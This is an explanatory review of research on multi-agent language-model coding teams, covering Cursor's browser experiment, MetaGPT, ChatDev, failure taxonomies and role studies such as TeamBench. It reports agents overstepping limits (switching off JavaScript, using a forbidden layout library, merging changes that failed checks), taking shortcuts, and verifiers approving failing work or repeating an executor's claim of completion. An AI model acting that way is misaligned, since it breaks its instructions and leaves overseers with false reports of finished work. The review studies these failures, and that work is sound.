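The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, but early visitors could not run the result. For *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 or so versions compiled cleanly, and the team had merged changes that failed automatic checks. These failures partly reflect Lin's decision to tolerate errors. The test showed that Cursor had published no version that a reader could check, but not that the browser had never worked, because 100 versions would cover only six minutes at the system's peak rate of about 1,000 changes an hour.

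Cursor soon added build instructions, and Willison (2026) got the browser running, as he described in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button on Google's home page. Willison found this very impressive. Specialists were harsher about the code. R&D World reported that Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called it "a tangle of spaghetti". In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst said it was impressive that the browser worked at all, but called it bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine".

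The amount of code is a poor measure of what the team achieved. A developer known as embedding-shapes, irritated by the publicity, built a small browser with a single agent in three days. It displayed web pages using 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender, according to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). The comparison is uneven because a person guided the single agent throughout, whereas people could only stop Cursor's agents during a run, not steer them.

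The agents used that freedom in ways Lin had not planned. They switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, while their engine for it was unfinished. They also used an existing library for page layout, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, which had not specified what the agents could borrow. In another case, an agent added an existing JavaScript engine. Lin recalls it explaining that other agents were still building the team's own engine and that it needed one in the meantime. Although the system was built on roles, the agent was planning around its partners' work, as shared-goal coordination requires.

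### Why similar rules had different results

Locks failed at Cursor with 20 agents and worked at Anthropic with 16, so the number of agents explains little of the difference. Cursor's later teams were much larger, but by then Lin had abandoned locks. Nobody has reported whether Carlini's lock files would work with hundreds of agents.

The design of the locks accounts most directly for the long waits. At Anthropic, each task had its own lock file, so a forgotten lock blocked one task. At Cursor, a single lock covered the file that everyone needed, so a forgotten lock could block the whole team. If each agent needs the file for ten minutes in every half hour of work, three agents are enough to keep it in constant use, and the other 17 only make the queue longer. Git also rejected a second claim automatically at Anthropic, whereas Cursor's agents could change the shared file without holding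 the lock.

Locking cannot explain why Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks, because they still did so after the locks were removed. The compiler project's tests may have helped its agents avoid this problem, since a failing test stays on the list until an agent fixes the underlying fault, and once the easy tests pass, only the hard ones are left. A browser also has detailed specifications, and Cursor's agents could compare screenshots of their pages with the correct result, but there is nearly always another small improvement to make. Separable tasks seem to matter too, since the compiler agents, using the same locks, got stuck on the Linux kernel as soon as they all faced one problem.

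The models also differed. Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could not produce a compiler that could handle any large real program. Lin had tried Opus 4.5, found that it stopped early and took shortcuts, and moved to OpenAI's models before building the team. A better model might have handled Cursor's lock correctly, but each agent would still have had to wait for the lock.

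Neither project is a controlled comparison. Carlini did not run the compiler team without locks or with a coordinator, and Lin changed models, prompts and instructions along with the structure of the team. Both worked for companies that sell coding agents and reported on their own systems. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites Lin's work as an example of a team design that people adjust by hand from run to run. In that paper's tests, the same ten agents could work as one group or as separate teams. Which structure was better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

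### Assigned or self-claimed: a controlled test

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) kept the models and tasks the same and varied how the agents got their work. The study appeared as a preprint in March and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. It treats a team of agents like a network of computers, for which engineers already have a law describing the limit on how much time extra machines can save.

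Amdahl's law, from 1967, starts from the fact that some steps must wait for others. If p is the share of the work that can go on in parallel and n is the number of agents, the team can be at most S times as fast as one agent:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If one agent would finish a job in 100 minutes and p = 0.9, ten minutes of the work must happen in sequence. Five agents can share the other 90 minutes of work and finish it in 18. The job then takes 28 minutes, so the team is about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. If p = 0.5, the sequential part takes 50 minutes and the shared part takes ten, so five agents are only about 1.7 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of agents could be no more than twice as fast. The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, so real teams will usually do worse.

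Each team in the experiment had one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) and had to write 20 short functions for a mathematics library, a sales-data program or a graphics program. In the most parallel version of each project, 18 of the 20 functions were independent of each other. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain in which each needed the one before it, and in the most serial version the chain had 16. The researchers repeated every combination five times.

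In the preassigned teams, an ordinary program assigned the functions before work began and gave any chain to a single agent. In the self-claiming teams, each agent saw a list of all tasks and their owners in every round, exchanged messages with its teammates and claimed tasks. Software prevented agents from claiming a function before the ones it depended on were complete, and a lock on each file stopped two agents from writing to it at once.

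| Median result | Preassigned | Self-claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Extra token use minus extra speed | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The typical self-claiming team was therefore slower than a single agent and used far more computing for the speed it achieved. In the last row of the table, a team that used three times as many tokens as one agent and worked twice as fast would score 1.

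As Amdahl's law predicts, the preassigned teams gained most on the most parallel projects and almost nothing on the most serial ones. Even in the most parallel condition, their median speed was 2.19 times that of one agent, significantly below the law's limit. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Claude's results, taken separately, were not significantly below the limit.

The self-claiming teams mostly failed in one of three ways. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes, replaced a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or tried to write a function before the one it depended on was ready. The file lock could block an edit only while another agent held the file. Once the file was free, any agent could replace its contents.

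Agents could also claim the same task. In one run, three Gemini agents announced in the first round that they had claimed the same number-formatting function. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Two versions that round differently could both look correct on their own and still break the code that uses them.

Idle agents also wasted rounds, even in preassigned teams. In one Gemini run on a mixed project, 45% of the replies contributed nothing. One agent finished its share and spent its remaining rounds offering help and congratulating its teammate. In a self-claiming team of four Claude agents, one reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked and standing by.

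The one advantage of self-claiming was that agents spent less time waiting for a slow teammate, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. This saved about a second per round, too little to make up for the time lost to conflicts and messages.

If anything, the speed figures overstate how fast self-claiming is. Every preassigned run finished within the limit on rounds, but some self-claiming runs didn't. The researchers repeated these runs up to two more times and left out those that still didn't finish. GPT-5.2 alone needed 60 repeats.

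The tasks, however, favoured preassignment. Each project was already divided into 20 small functions, with precise descriptions and a list of which depended on which, so a program could distribute them sensibly in advance. Carlini could not have given the compiler agents such a list, because many of the bugs emerged only during the work. The functions were also so short that messages took up a large part of the effort, whereas Carlini's agents sent none. We can therefore learn little from this result about lock files in a large project with good tests.

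The result doesn't show that a team needs a coordinator agent either. Mieczkowski and colleagues call their preassigned teams "centralized", but no language model directed them, and no agent had a role such as planner or reviewer. Preassignment, which beat self-claiming, was also a fixed rule, and it left the agents no choice about who did what. A later section covers controlled tests of agent roles.

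The researchers suggest, but did not test, borrowing load-balancing methods from distributed computing, which assign tasks while the work is under way. For example, a program could give the next available task to whichever agent is free. Two agents would then never receive the same task, and a slow agent would not hold up work that others could do.

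## MetaGPT: a software company made of fixed roles

The agents in the last experiment had different tasks but did the same kind of work. In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), each agent has one of five fixed roles in a simulated software company: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer, or QA engineer, who tests the program. A user types a short request, and each agent does its part and passes the result on until the program is finished.

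### One request through five agents

The paper illustrates the process with a colour meter, a small program that shows the red, green and blue values of the colour under the mouse pointer. (The example begins with a request for a drawing program and then switches, so the paper seems to mix two runs.)

1. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document. It lists the goals, what users will want to do, competing programs and the features needed. One goal is that the values update in real time as the pointer moves.
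2. The architect turns this document into a technical design. It chooses the programming libraries, including one that captures the screen's pixels, names the files, and defines how the parts of the program call each other.
3. The project manager makes each file a separate task.
4. The engineer writes the code for each file.
5. The QA engineer writes unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code.

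The product manager asked for a program that reads colours off the screen, but one of the finished files, printed in the paper, opens a standard window where the user picks a colour by hand. Another file may contain the missing feature, but the printed tests would pass without it, because they check only that the picker starts with black and remembers a new colour.

### The operating procedure

Many companies write down who produces which document and who receives it. Hong and colleagues call this a standardized operating procedure (SOP) and build one into the agents' role prompts. Each role has a name, a job description, a goal, constraints and its own tools. For example, the product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code. MetaGPT's project page summarizes the idea as "Code = SOP(Team)".

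The agents exchange documents in a set format instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They also want to prevent small talk, such as one agent asking another whether it has had lunch.

All documents go into a message pool that every agent can read. Much of it would be irrelevant to any one role, so each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs and starts work once they have arrived. MetaGPT's tutorial *MultiAgent 101* builds a team of three this way. The coder subscribes to user requests, the tester to the coder's output, and the reviewer to the tester's output. These subscriptions set the order of work without any agent directing the others. If the tester also subscribed to the reviewer's comments, criticism would lead to new tests, and the tester and reviewer would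 work in a loop.

Software delivers the messages and fixes which actions each role can take, so a tester cannot start early or rewrite the design document. The content of each agent's work depends only on its prompt and the documents it reads, so an architect could still design a feature that the product manager never requested.

In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it, and they missed errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer write and run tests. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements and the design, fixes it and runs the tests again, up to three times.

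The agents decide little about how they coordinate. The designer has divided the work into five jobs, and only the project manager divides it further. The work ends when the last agent finishes or the run reaches a preset limit. The paper describes no procedure for disagreements, although the architect's design has a field for anything unclear, which the architect filled in with "The requirement is clear to me" in the colour meter example.

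### Results from 2023

When it appeared, MetaGPT set records on two programming benchmarks whose problems each require a short piece of code. With GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, it solved 85.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 in MBPP on the first attempt.

Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT's HumanEval score with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. But in their own tests, GPT-4 alone averaged 72.4%, and 81.2% when a program extracted the code from its replies. The repair loop accounted for 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score, so without it the five roles reached about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 with the extraction program. The roles seem to have added very little on this benchmark, which is not surprising because writing a single function leaves little for a role such as product manager to do.

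Whole programs are a fairer test. Hong and colleagues wrote 70 requests for small games and data tools and compared MetaGPT with other systems on seven of them. People graded each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and needed 0.83 human corrections per program, while ChatDev, a rival team of agents, averaged 2.25 and needed 2.5. The repair loop raised MetaGPT's grade only from 3.67 to 3.75 but cut corrections from 2.25 to 0.83. Without the loop, its average grade over all 70 requests was 3.36.

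They also removed roles to see which ones mattered:

| Agents | Grade (1–4) | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did much better than the engineer alone, but the test used only two programs and left out the QA engineer. Each extra role also brought another document and more computation. A single agent that wrote the requirements and the design before coding might have improved as much, but the paper reports no such comparison. The next section covers experiments that separate these effects by removing role prompts.

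The choice of model mattered about as much as the roles. On five of the requests, the same company of agents averaged 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model.

### ChatDev: roles in conversation

ChatDev also simulates a software company, but its agents talk in pairs. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided the work into design, coding and testing, in that order, and split these phases into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. For example, a reviewer points out an endless loop and a programmer fixes it. The programmer can first ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing library, and Qian and colleagues found that this reduced errors. The pair stops when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the solution goes on to the next phase,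 so later agents don't have to read the whole conversation.

Qian and colleagues also compared the two systems and got the opposite result. In their tests, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. But the two papers used different requests and measures, and Qian and colleagues ran both systems on GPT-3.5, a model that makes MetaGPT noticeably worse. The comparisons therefore don't show whether documents or conversations work better.

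### A new requirement halfway through

Like other role-based teams, MetaGPT depends on each agent keeping to its role and on their combined work being what the user wanted. Its designer must also know beforehand how to divide the work. If the requirements change midway, the agents may do their original jobs correctly and still produce the wrong program.

MetaGPT's user guide *Incremental Development* gives the example of a user who already has a snake game and wants to add an enemy that appears at random, lasts five seconds and ends the game if the snake eats it. Suppose this request arrived earlier, while the engineer was still writing the original game. Given the roles and subscriptions in the paper, the agents could respond as follows.

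| Agent | What it works from | Response to the new enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Could add it to the requirements, but has finished its turn |
| Architect | The requirements document | None until that document changes |
| Project manager | The design | None until the design changes |
| Engineer | The design, the task list and test results | Repairs errors, but a missing enemy causes none |
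| QA engineer | The code | Tests the game without an enemy |

Only the product manager is assigned to interpret new requests, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users find it hard to interrupt running agents or restart them from a chosen point. In practice, the user waits for the game and then starts a new run on the same project folder. The product manager adds the new requirement to the requirements document, and the other roles work through it in turn. In the guide's demonstration, the last request for code timed out, but the requested enemy was already in the requirements document, so another run could implement it.

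MetaGPT's procedure cannot handle some changes. According to the guide, MetaGPT discards a request that a particular function perform a specific operation, because the procedure goes from overall requirements to diagrams to code and has no step for such instructions. An engineer with more freedom could probably make the change in a minute. The guide says MetaGPT does accept bug reports, which it treats as new requirements.

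This case supports Hua and colleagues' claim that static roles limit adaptability, but most of the rigidity comes from the subscriptions. If the engineer also subscribed to user requests, it could add the enemy during the run without changing roles. But it might then work from different requirements than the QA engineer, which the single line of documents is meant to prevent.

Hong and colleagues recognise that real companies change their procedures as they work. They tried a limited form of this by having each agent review feedback from past projects and rewrite the constraints in its own role prompt before starting a new project. This lets the agents learn between projects, but they cannot change how they communicate.

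### How teams with roles fail

Most failures in such teams do not come from agents stepping outside their roles. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, examined seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Human experts read 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. Working without a fixed list of errors, they noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into 14 kinds of failure, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

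Annotators then labelled some traces separately to test the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model used the same definitions to label more than 1,600 traces, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
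| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 traces, reported shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures.

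Agents disobeyed their role in only 1.5% of the failures, about an eighth as often as they disobeyed the task. The assumption that agents keep to their roles was therefore fairly accurate. In one exception, from ChatDev, the chief product officer made final decisions that belonged to the chief executive. The low rate of disobedience doesn't mean the roles were good, though, because a failure caused by obeying a vague or badly chosen role is counted under another heading.

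Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev's results somewhat by rewriting its role prompts so that only the higher-ranking agent in a pair could end the conversation. With the same model, the success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of three tasks. They separately changed the procedure so that work could end only after the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with the reviewers' comments, which raised the success rate to 40.6%. With so few tasks, the difference between the two changes could easily be chance, and most programs still failed under both.

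### What traces show about causes

A trace shows the order of events, but not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. If the snake game lacks its enemy and the QA engineer approves it, an annotator can see that the check failed, but the cause could be the QA engineer's prompt, a gap in the requirements document, or a model too weak to notice the omission. Changing one of these and running the team again gives better evidence of the cause, so the ChatDev experiments are more informative about causes than the percentages are.

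*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because failures can have several interacting causes. It examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the same behaviors are just as common in successful runs. If agents repeat a step in 30% of failed runs and also in 30% of successful runs, the repetition probably isn't what makes runs fail.

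The categories can still help identify a weak point. In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents worked in sequence, as in MetaGPT, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. The paper classes this as a failure of checking. Another of its cases did not fit neatly into any one category.

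The shares also depend on which systems the researchers sampled. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST comes from teams that share a workspace and a program that directs them. Some of its failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own record.

In December 2025, Cemri and colleagues worked with IBM researchers to apply MAST to agents that handle computer outages. They wanted to replace a bare success rate with a profile of each system's failures, so that engineers would know where to look first.

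### Roles created during the work

Later systems fix less of the organisation before a request arrives. *Think-on-Process* (2024) generates a new development process for each request, which ChatDev then follows. The seven available roles stay the same, but an agent's role can change from one phase to the next.

AgentVerse, another system from 2023, recruits a team for each task by asking a language model to list suitable agents. Users don't have to know the roles beforehand, but the recruiting step can fail. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, in which AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model. Output in the wrong format left the system without a final answer, and caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on a broad knowledge test. The recruiting step was a notable source of these errors because the model had to list a set number of agents in an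 exact format.

The planners on Cursor's browser team also create some roles during the work, adding subplanners and workers as needed, so the team can reorganise if part of the browser turns out to be larger than expected. MetaGPT's five agents could not do this. Cursor's planners still assign the work, whereas some newer systems, covered in a later section, let agents choose their own roles.

MetaGPT is now also a general toolkit in which users define their own roles, often in about ten lines of code. Its developers now describe the simulated software company as a laboratory project for demonstrating the toolkit rather than a tool for production work.

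## Planner, executor and reviewer: removing and enforcing roles

The MetaGPT tests could not separate the effect of a role from that of an extra agent. A cleaner test keeps the same agents and changes only their instructions. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) does this with three agents that all use the same model. A planner breaks a problem into steps, an executor works through them to an answer, and a reviewer criticises the answer.

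### The team and its evaluator

The problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and SciBench, a set of college science questions. The team has up to six cycles for each problem, and in every cycle the planner, executor and reviewer each take one turn. If the reviewer approves the answer, a program submits it to an evaluator, a language model that has the correct answer. A pass ends the run. After a fail, the evaluator writes a hint for fixing the answer without revealing the correct one, and the team continues. If the reviewer does not approve, the next cycle starts with no new outside information. A team that never submits gets one grade after its sixth cycle.

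In the ordinary version, each agent has a role prompt. The planner must not calculate or state a final answer, and the reviewer should approve only a complete answer. In the role-free version, all three agents have the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Each agent is also asked for its current best answer and whether it agrees to submit. The third agent's agreement counts as approval, so this agent has the reviewer's power to approve without the reviewer's role prompt.

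A further version enforces the roles through message formats. The planner cannot give an answer because its format has no field for one. The executor receives the plan as data, and the reviewer can accept or reject the executor's answer but has no field for its own. A program sends back any message that breaks the format, up to a limit. In Hübner's terms, this changes the ban on planner answers from a norm that agents can break into one they cannot.

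Yang and colleagues gave the ordinary and role-free teams the same model, number of agents, order of turns, limit on model calls and evaluator. Agents in both kinds of team also had the same access to their teammates' messages and to the evaluator's feedback. However, the feedback appeared inside the role prompts in one version and in the shared history in the other, and only the role-free prompt asked the planner for an answer.

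### Why the team without roles recovered more often

Removing the role prompts largely ended specialisation. The share of first cycles in which all three agents stated their own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 84.6%, depending on the model. The planner's behaviour changed most. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the planner never stated an answer when it had its role prompt but nearly always did without it, so the team became three solvers working one after another.

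Removing the roles did not make the team's first submitted answers worse. Gemma 4 got 80.2% of the mathematics problems right with or without roles. Llama 3.3 70B's score barely changed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored five percentage points higher without roles.

The teams differed in recovery, the share of runs with a wrong first answer that still end with the right one. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 on 1,600 mathematics problems.

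| Version | Recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts | 22.2% | 84.6% |
| One identical prompt | 60.9% | 92.1% |
| One identical prompt, no feedback from the evaluator | 5.1% | 81.3% |
| Roles enforced by message formats | 31.4% | 82.4% |

With feedback, the role-free team also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark. The main reason seems to be that the reviewer with a role often refused to submit. In runs that began with a wrong answer, Gemma 4's team submitted 1.27 times on average with roles and 3.20 times without. The team with roles never submitted in 84 of 316 such runs. Llama 3.3's team with roles never submitted in 205 of 276 runs, and its recovery rate was 1.4%.

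The role prompt included a rule against approving in a cycle that had just received a fail, but this rule applied to only 19% of the refusals by Gemma 4's reviewer. In later cycles where it was free to approve, the reviewer still refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent instructed to criticise will look for flaws.

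They tested this explanation by leaving every role prompt unchanged and having the program submit the answer in each cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 mathematics problems with Gemma 4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. The role-free team recovered 54.9% of the time on the same problems. Among the problems that both teams first got wrong, each team solved seven that the other did not.

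A second analysis compared how well the teams used each verdict from the evaluator. Across all models and both benchmarks, both teams started with a wrong answer in 998 cases. The team with roles went on to a second verdict in 491 of these cases, and the role-free team in 946. The second verdict was a pass 26.7% of the time with roles and 22.4% without. The role-free team therefore received more verdicts but was not noticeably better at using them.

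Yang and colleagues cut each role-free run short so that both teams had the same number of verdicts. Recovery was then 0.9 points higher with roles (95% interval −1.4 to 3.3). This comparison is weaker than the narrow interval suggests, because in about half the cases the team with roles had received only one verdict, so neither team had a chance to recover and the result was a tie by design. The grading also counted some runs as failures although the team held a correct answer that it had not submitted. Correcting this flaw raises the advantage of roles to 2.9 points (0.4 to 5.4). Roles may therefore help a team use feedback slightly better, but in this experiment they did far more harm by reducing the feedback it got.

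### A role also assigns decision rights

In this team, telling one agent to "review the answer" also let it decide when the others would get feedback from the evaluator. The ordinary team adapted badly after a failure, as Hua and colleagues would expect of static roles. But the forced-submission test closed the gap by removing only the reviewer's veto, while keeping the division of work.

A strict reviewer is more useful when each submission takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate. Suppose the editor of the bus report can send drafts to the transport office. If the office replies within a minute and points out that the fare table is old, sending three rough drafts is better than polishing one. If an official needs a day to read each draft, the editor should catch as many errors as possible first. Yang and colleagues make the same point about evaluations that are resource-intensive or unreliable.

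The study's evaluator knew the correct answer, and the team could consult it in every cycle with no penalty beyond using up that cycle. Each run stopped at the first correct answer, so a later attempt could not replace it with a wrong one. These conditions favour whichever team submits most often. The problems were limited to mathematics and science questions with one right answer, and all three models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

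Parts of the study were also exploratory. The main comparison depends on the role-free team with feedback, which Yang and colleagues added after setting their original analysis plan. They ran the forced-submission test once, with one model on one benchmark. The recovery gap for Gemma 4 on mathematics is too large to be chance, and a second run reproduced it, but nobody has shown that it extends to other kinds of team.

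In the version without feedback, deleting the role prompts also deleted the evaluator's feedback, because the prompts contained the slot for it. The agents never learned that their answer was wrong, and in 84.5% of the failed runs with Gemma 4 the team kept the same answer to the end. Someone who compared only this version with the ordinary team would wrongly conclude that roles quadruple recovery, from 5.1% to 22.2%, when the difference came from the missing feedback.

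### Roles enforced by message formats

With roles enforced, no planner stated a final answer in the first cycle, as intended. Enforcement also made reviewers approve more often. For Llama 3.3, recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, close to the role-free team's 14.7%.

However, 8.0% of the enforced runs with Gemma 4, 9.9% with gpt-oss and 17.0% with Llama 3.3 never finished, because the agents ran out of attempts to produce a correctly formatted message. If these runs are counted as wrong, enforcement lowered Gemma 4's final accuracy by 2.3 points and made no significant difference for the other two models. If they are excluded, enforcement raised accuracy for all three models by between 1.9 and 4.5 points. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to count unfinished runs as wrong, which is fairer because enforcement caused most of these failures.

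A format controls only what an agent writes in each field, so an enforced planner could still work out the whole solution and present it as a plan. A language model judged a sample of first cycles and found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of those with enforced roles.

### TeamBench: roles enforced by file permissions

Restricting what an agent can see and change is a stronger form of enforcement. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent in a separate container with its own file permissions, so no agent has enough access to do a whole task alone. Most of the tasks involve repairing or writing software.

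| Agent | Full requirements | Program files | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Can read | No access | No |
| Executor | Sees only a short brief | Can edit and run | No |
| Verifier | Can read | Can read but not run | Yes |

Suppose the executor's brief is to fix a login page, but the full requirements also include keeping old accounts working. The executor learns of this condition only if the planner mentions it. The verifier is supposed to notice if the fix locks out old accounts. A program then runs fixed tests on the result, so the verifier's judgement can be checked too.

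Kim and colleagues measured what each role contributes by running 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and removing one agent at a time. They also ran a lone agent with full access. The score was the share of tests that the work passed. Adding the planner raised the average score by 2.4 points, while removing the verifier raised it by 5.5 points. The full team beat the lone agent by only 0.5 points on average, which could be chance.

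That average combines large gains and losses. The team did 15.7 points better on the fifth of tasks where the lone agent scored lowest, and 8.8 points better on the next fifth. On the other three fifths, it did 6.8 to 10.1 points worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that planning helps when a lone agent makes little progress, while the verifier's interventions damage work already close to passing.

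Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the same solo scores were used both to sort the tasks and to compare with the team's scores. A very low score is partly bad luck, so almost any second attempt would tend to improve on it. For the same reason, a second attempt would tend to fall short of a very high score.

Results from 13 models on 90 tasks raise another doubt about the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the tasks alone and 27.8% as a team, but a lone Sonnet agent restricted to the executor's tools and brief also passed 27.8%. GPT-5.4 passed 12.2% alone, 27.8% as a team, and 35.6% as a lone agent with the same restrictions. For nine of the 13 models, the restricted agent did at least as well as the full team, so something other than a lack of teammates must have held some of the solo agents back. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained little from a team, passing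 35.6% alone and 37.8% as a team.

Information also got lost between the agents. In a sample of 792 runs, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The executor may have acted on some conditions without repeating the exact words, so the true loss is probably smaller.

### Reviewers that refuse and verifiers that approve

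TeamBench's verifiers made the opposite mistake to the reviewers in the mathematics teams. In runs that mixed models from three companies, they approved 49% of the work that failed the tests. This approval rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. They rejected only 7% of the work that passed. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. In nearly half of all runs, the verifier produced no valid verdict. If those runs count as faulty work that the verifier did not approve, the approval rate for faulty work falls to 22%.

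The verifiers had a hard job because they could not run the program and had to rely on the executor's test logs. People found it hard too. In 11 sessions with three-person teams under the same permissions, the verifier approved the work every time, although the work passed only 60% of the checks on average.

The two experiments show why it is hard to decide how strict a reviewer should be without knowing what its approval does. In the mathematics team, approving a wrong answer brought a helpful hint, so refusing approval was the more harmful mistake. In TeamBench, approval certified the work as finished, so a wrong approval left the fault uncorrected.

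Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles with roles set only by prompts, using 25 tasks and models from three companies. The teams passed 40.5% of runs with enforcement and 42.7% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agents' behaviour differed more than their pass rates. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt told them not to, and 72 times under enforcement. But executors did the planner's work more often under enforcement, 416 times compared with 261, perhaps because they could no longer read all the information the planner had.

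As a result, the overall share of turns that broke a role was almost the same, at 6.2% with enforcement and 6.4% without. Disobeying a role was also rare in the traces that Cemri and colleagues annotated. Enforcement is therefore more useful for guaranteeing that agents keep to their roles than for raising the pass rate. A verifier's approval is independent only if the verifier has not rewritten the code it is approving, and a prompt cannot ensure that.

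### Roles learned from past runs

When designers write roles by hand, they guess how to divide the work. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) derived roles from records of earlier teamwork instead. Their teams of three search a collection of documents to answer questions that need several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

For one benchmark, MuSiQue, Liu and colleagues started with 64 past runs. They summarized each agent's actions up to a given turn in 30 numbers, including how often it had searched and how much useful evidence it had found. They trained a small network to predict from these numbers what the agent would do next, whether it would find evidence later and how well the team would score. They then grouped similar turns and turned each group into a role with a written instruction, which produced a researcher, an analyst and a verifier. Finally,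 they trained the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to work in these roles, rewarding it for useful individual turns as well as for the final answer.

The table gives the share of 200 questions that each kind of team answered exactly right.

| Roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from past runs | 31.5% | 49.0% | 30.0% |
| None | 20.0% | 38.0% | 33.5% |
| Hand-written | 13.0% | 31.5% | 33.0% |
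| Random | 16.5% | 36.0% | 34.5% |
| Learned, then shuffled | 8.5% | 42.3% | 33.5% |

On the first two benchmarks, teams with learned roles did best, and teams with hand-written roles did worse than teams with no roles. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, teams with learned roles did worst of the three, though they still beat a single agent, which scored 27.0%.

Much of the lead on MuSiQue probably comes from training. In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the team for the same number of steps, with and without the learned roles and with and without rewards for individual turns. The version with both scored 30.0%. Removing only the roles lowered this to 26.5%, a difference of seven questions. The version with neither scored 29.0%, compared with 20.0% for the team without roles in the table. They trained each version only once, so the effect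 of the roles could be close to zero.

The learned roles did change behaviour. The researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns, the analyst in 85.8% and the verifier in 61.3%. These habits stayed with the role when Liu and colleagues gave it to a different agent or changed its place in the order. As in the mathematics teams, agents can specialise clearly without making the team much more accurate.

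### Different models in different roles

If a team uses different models instead of copies of one, its designer can give each model the role it does best. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested all 16 planner-executor pairings of four commercial models on five kinds of task. Comparing accuracy alone would favour expensive teams, so they asked whether a mixed team beat what the same money would buy from teams that used only one of its two models.

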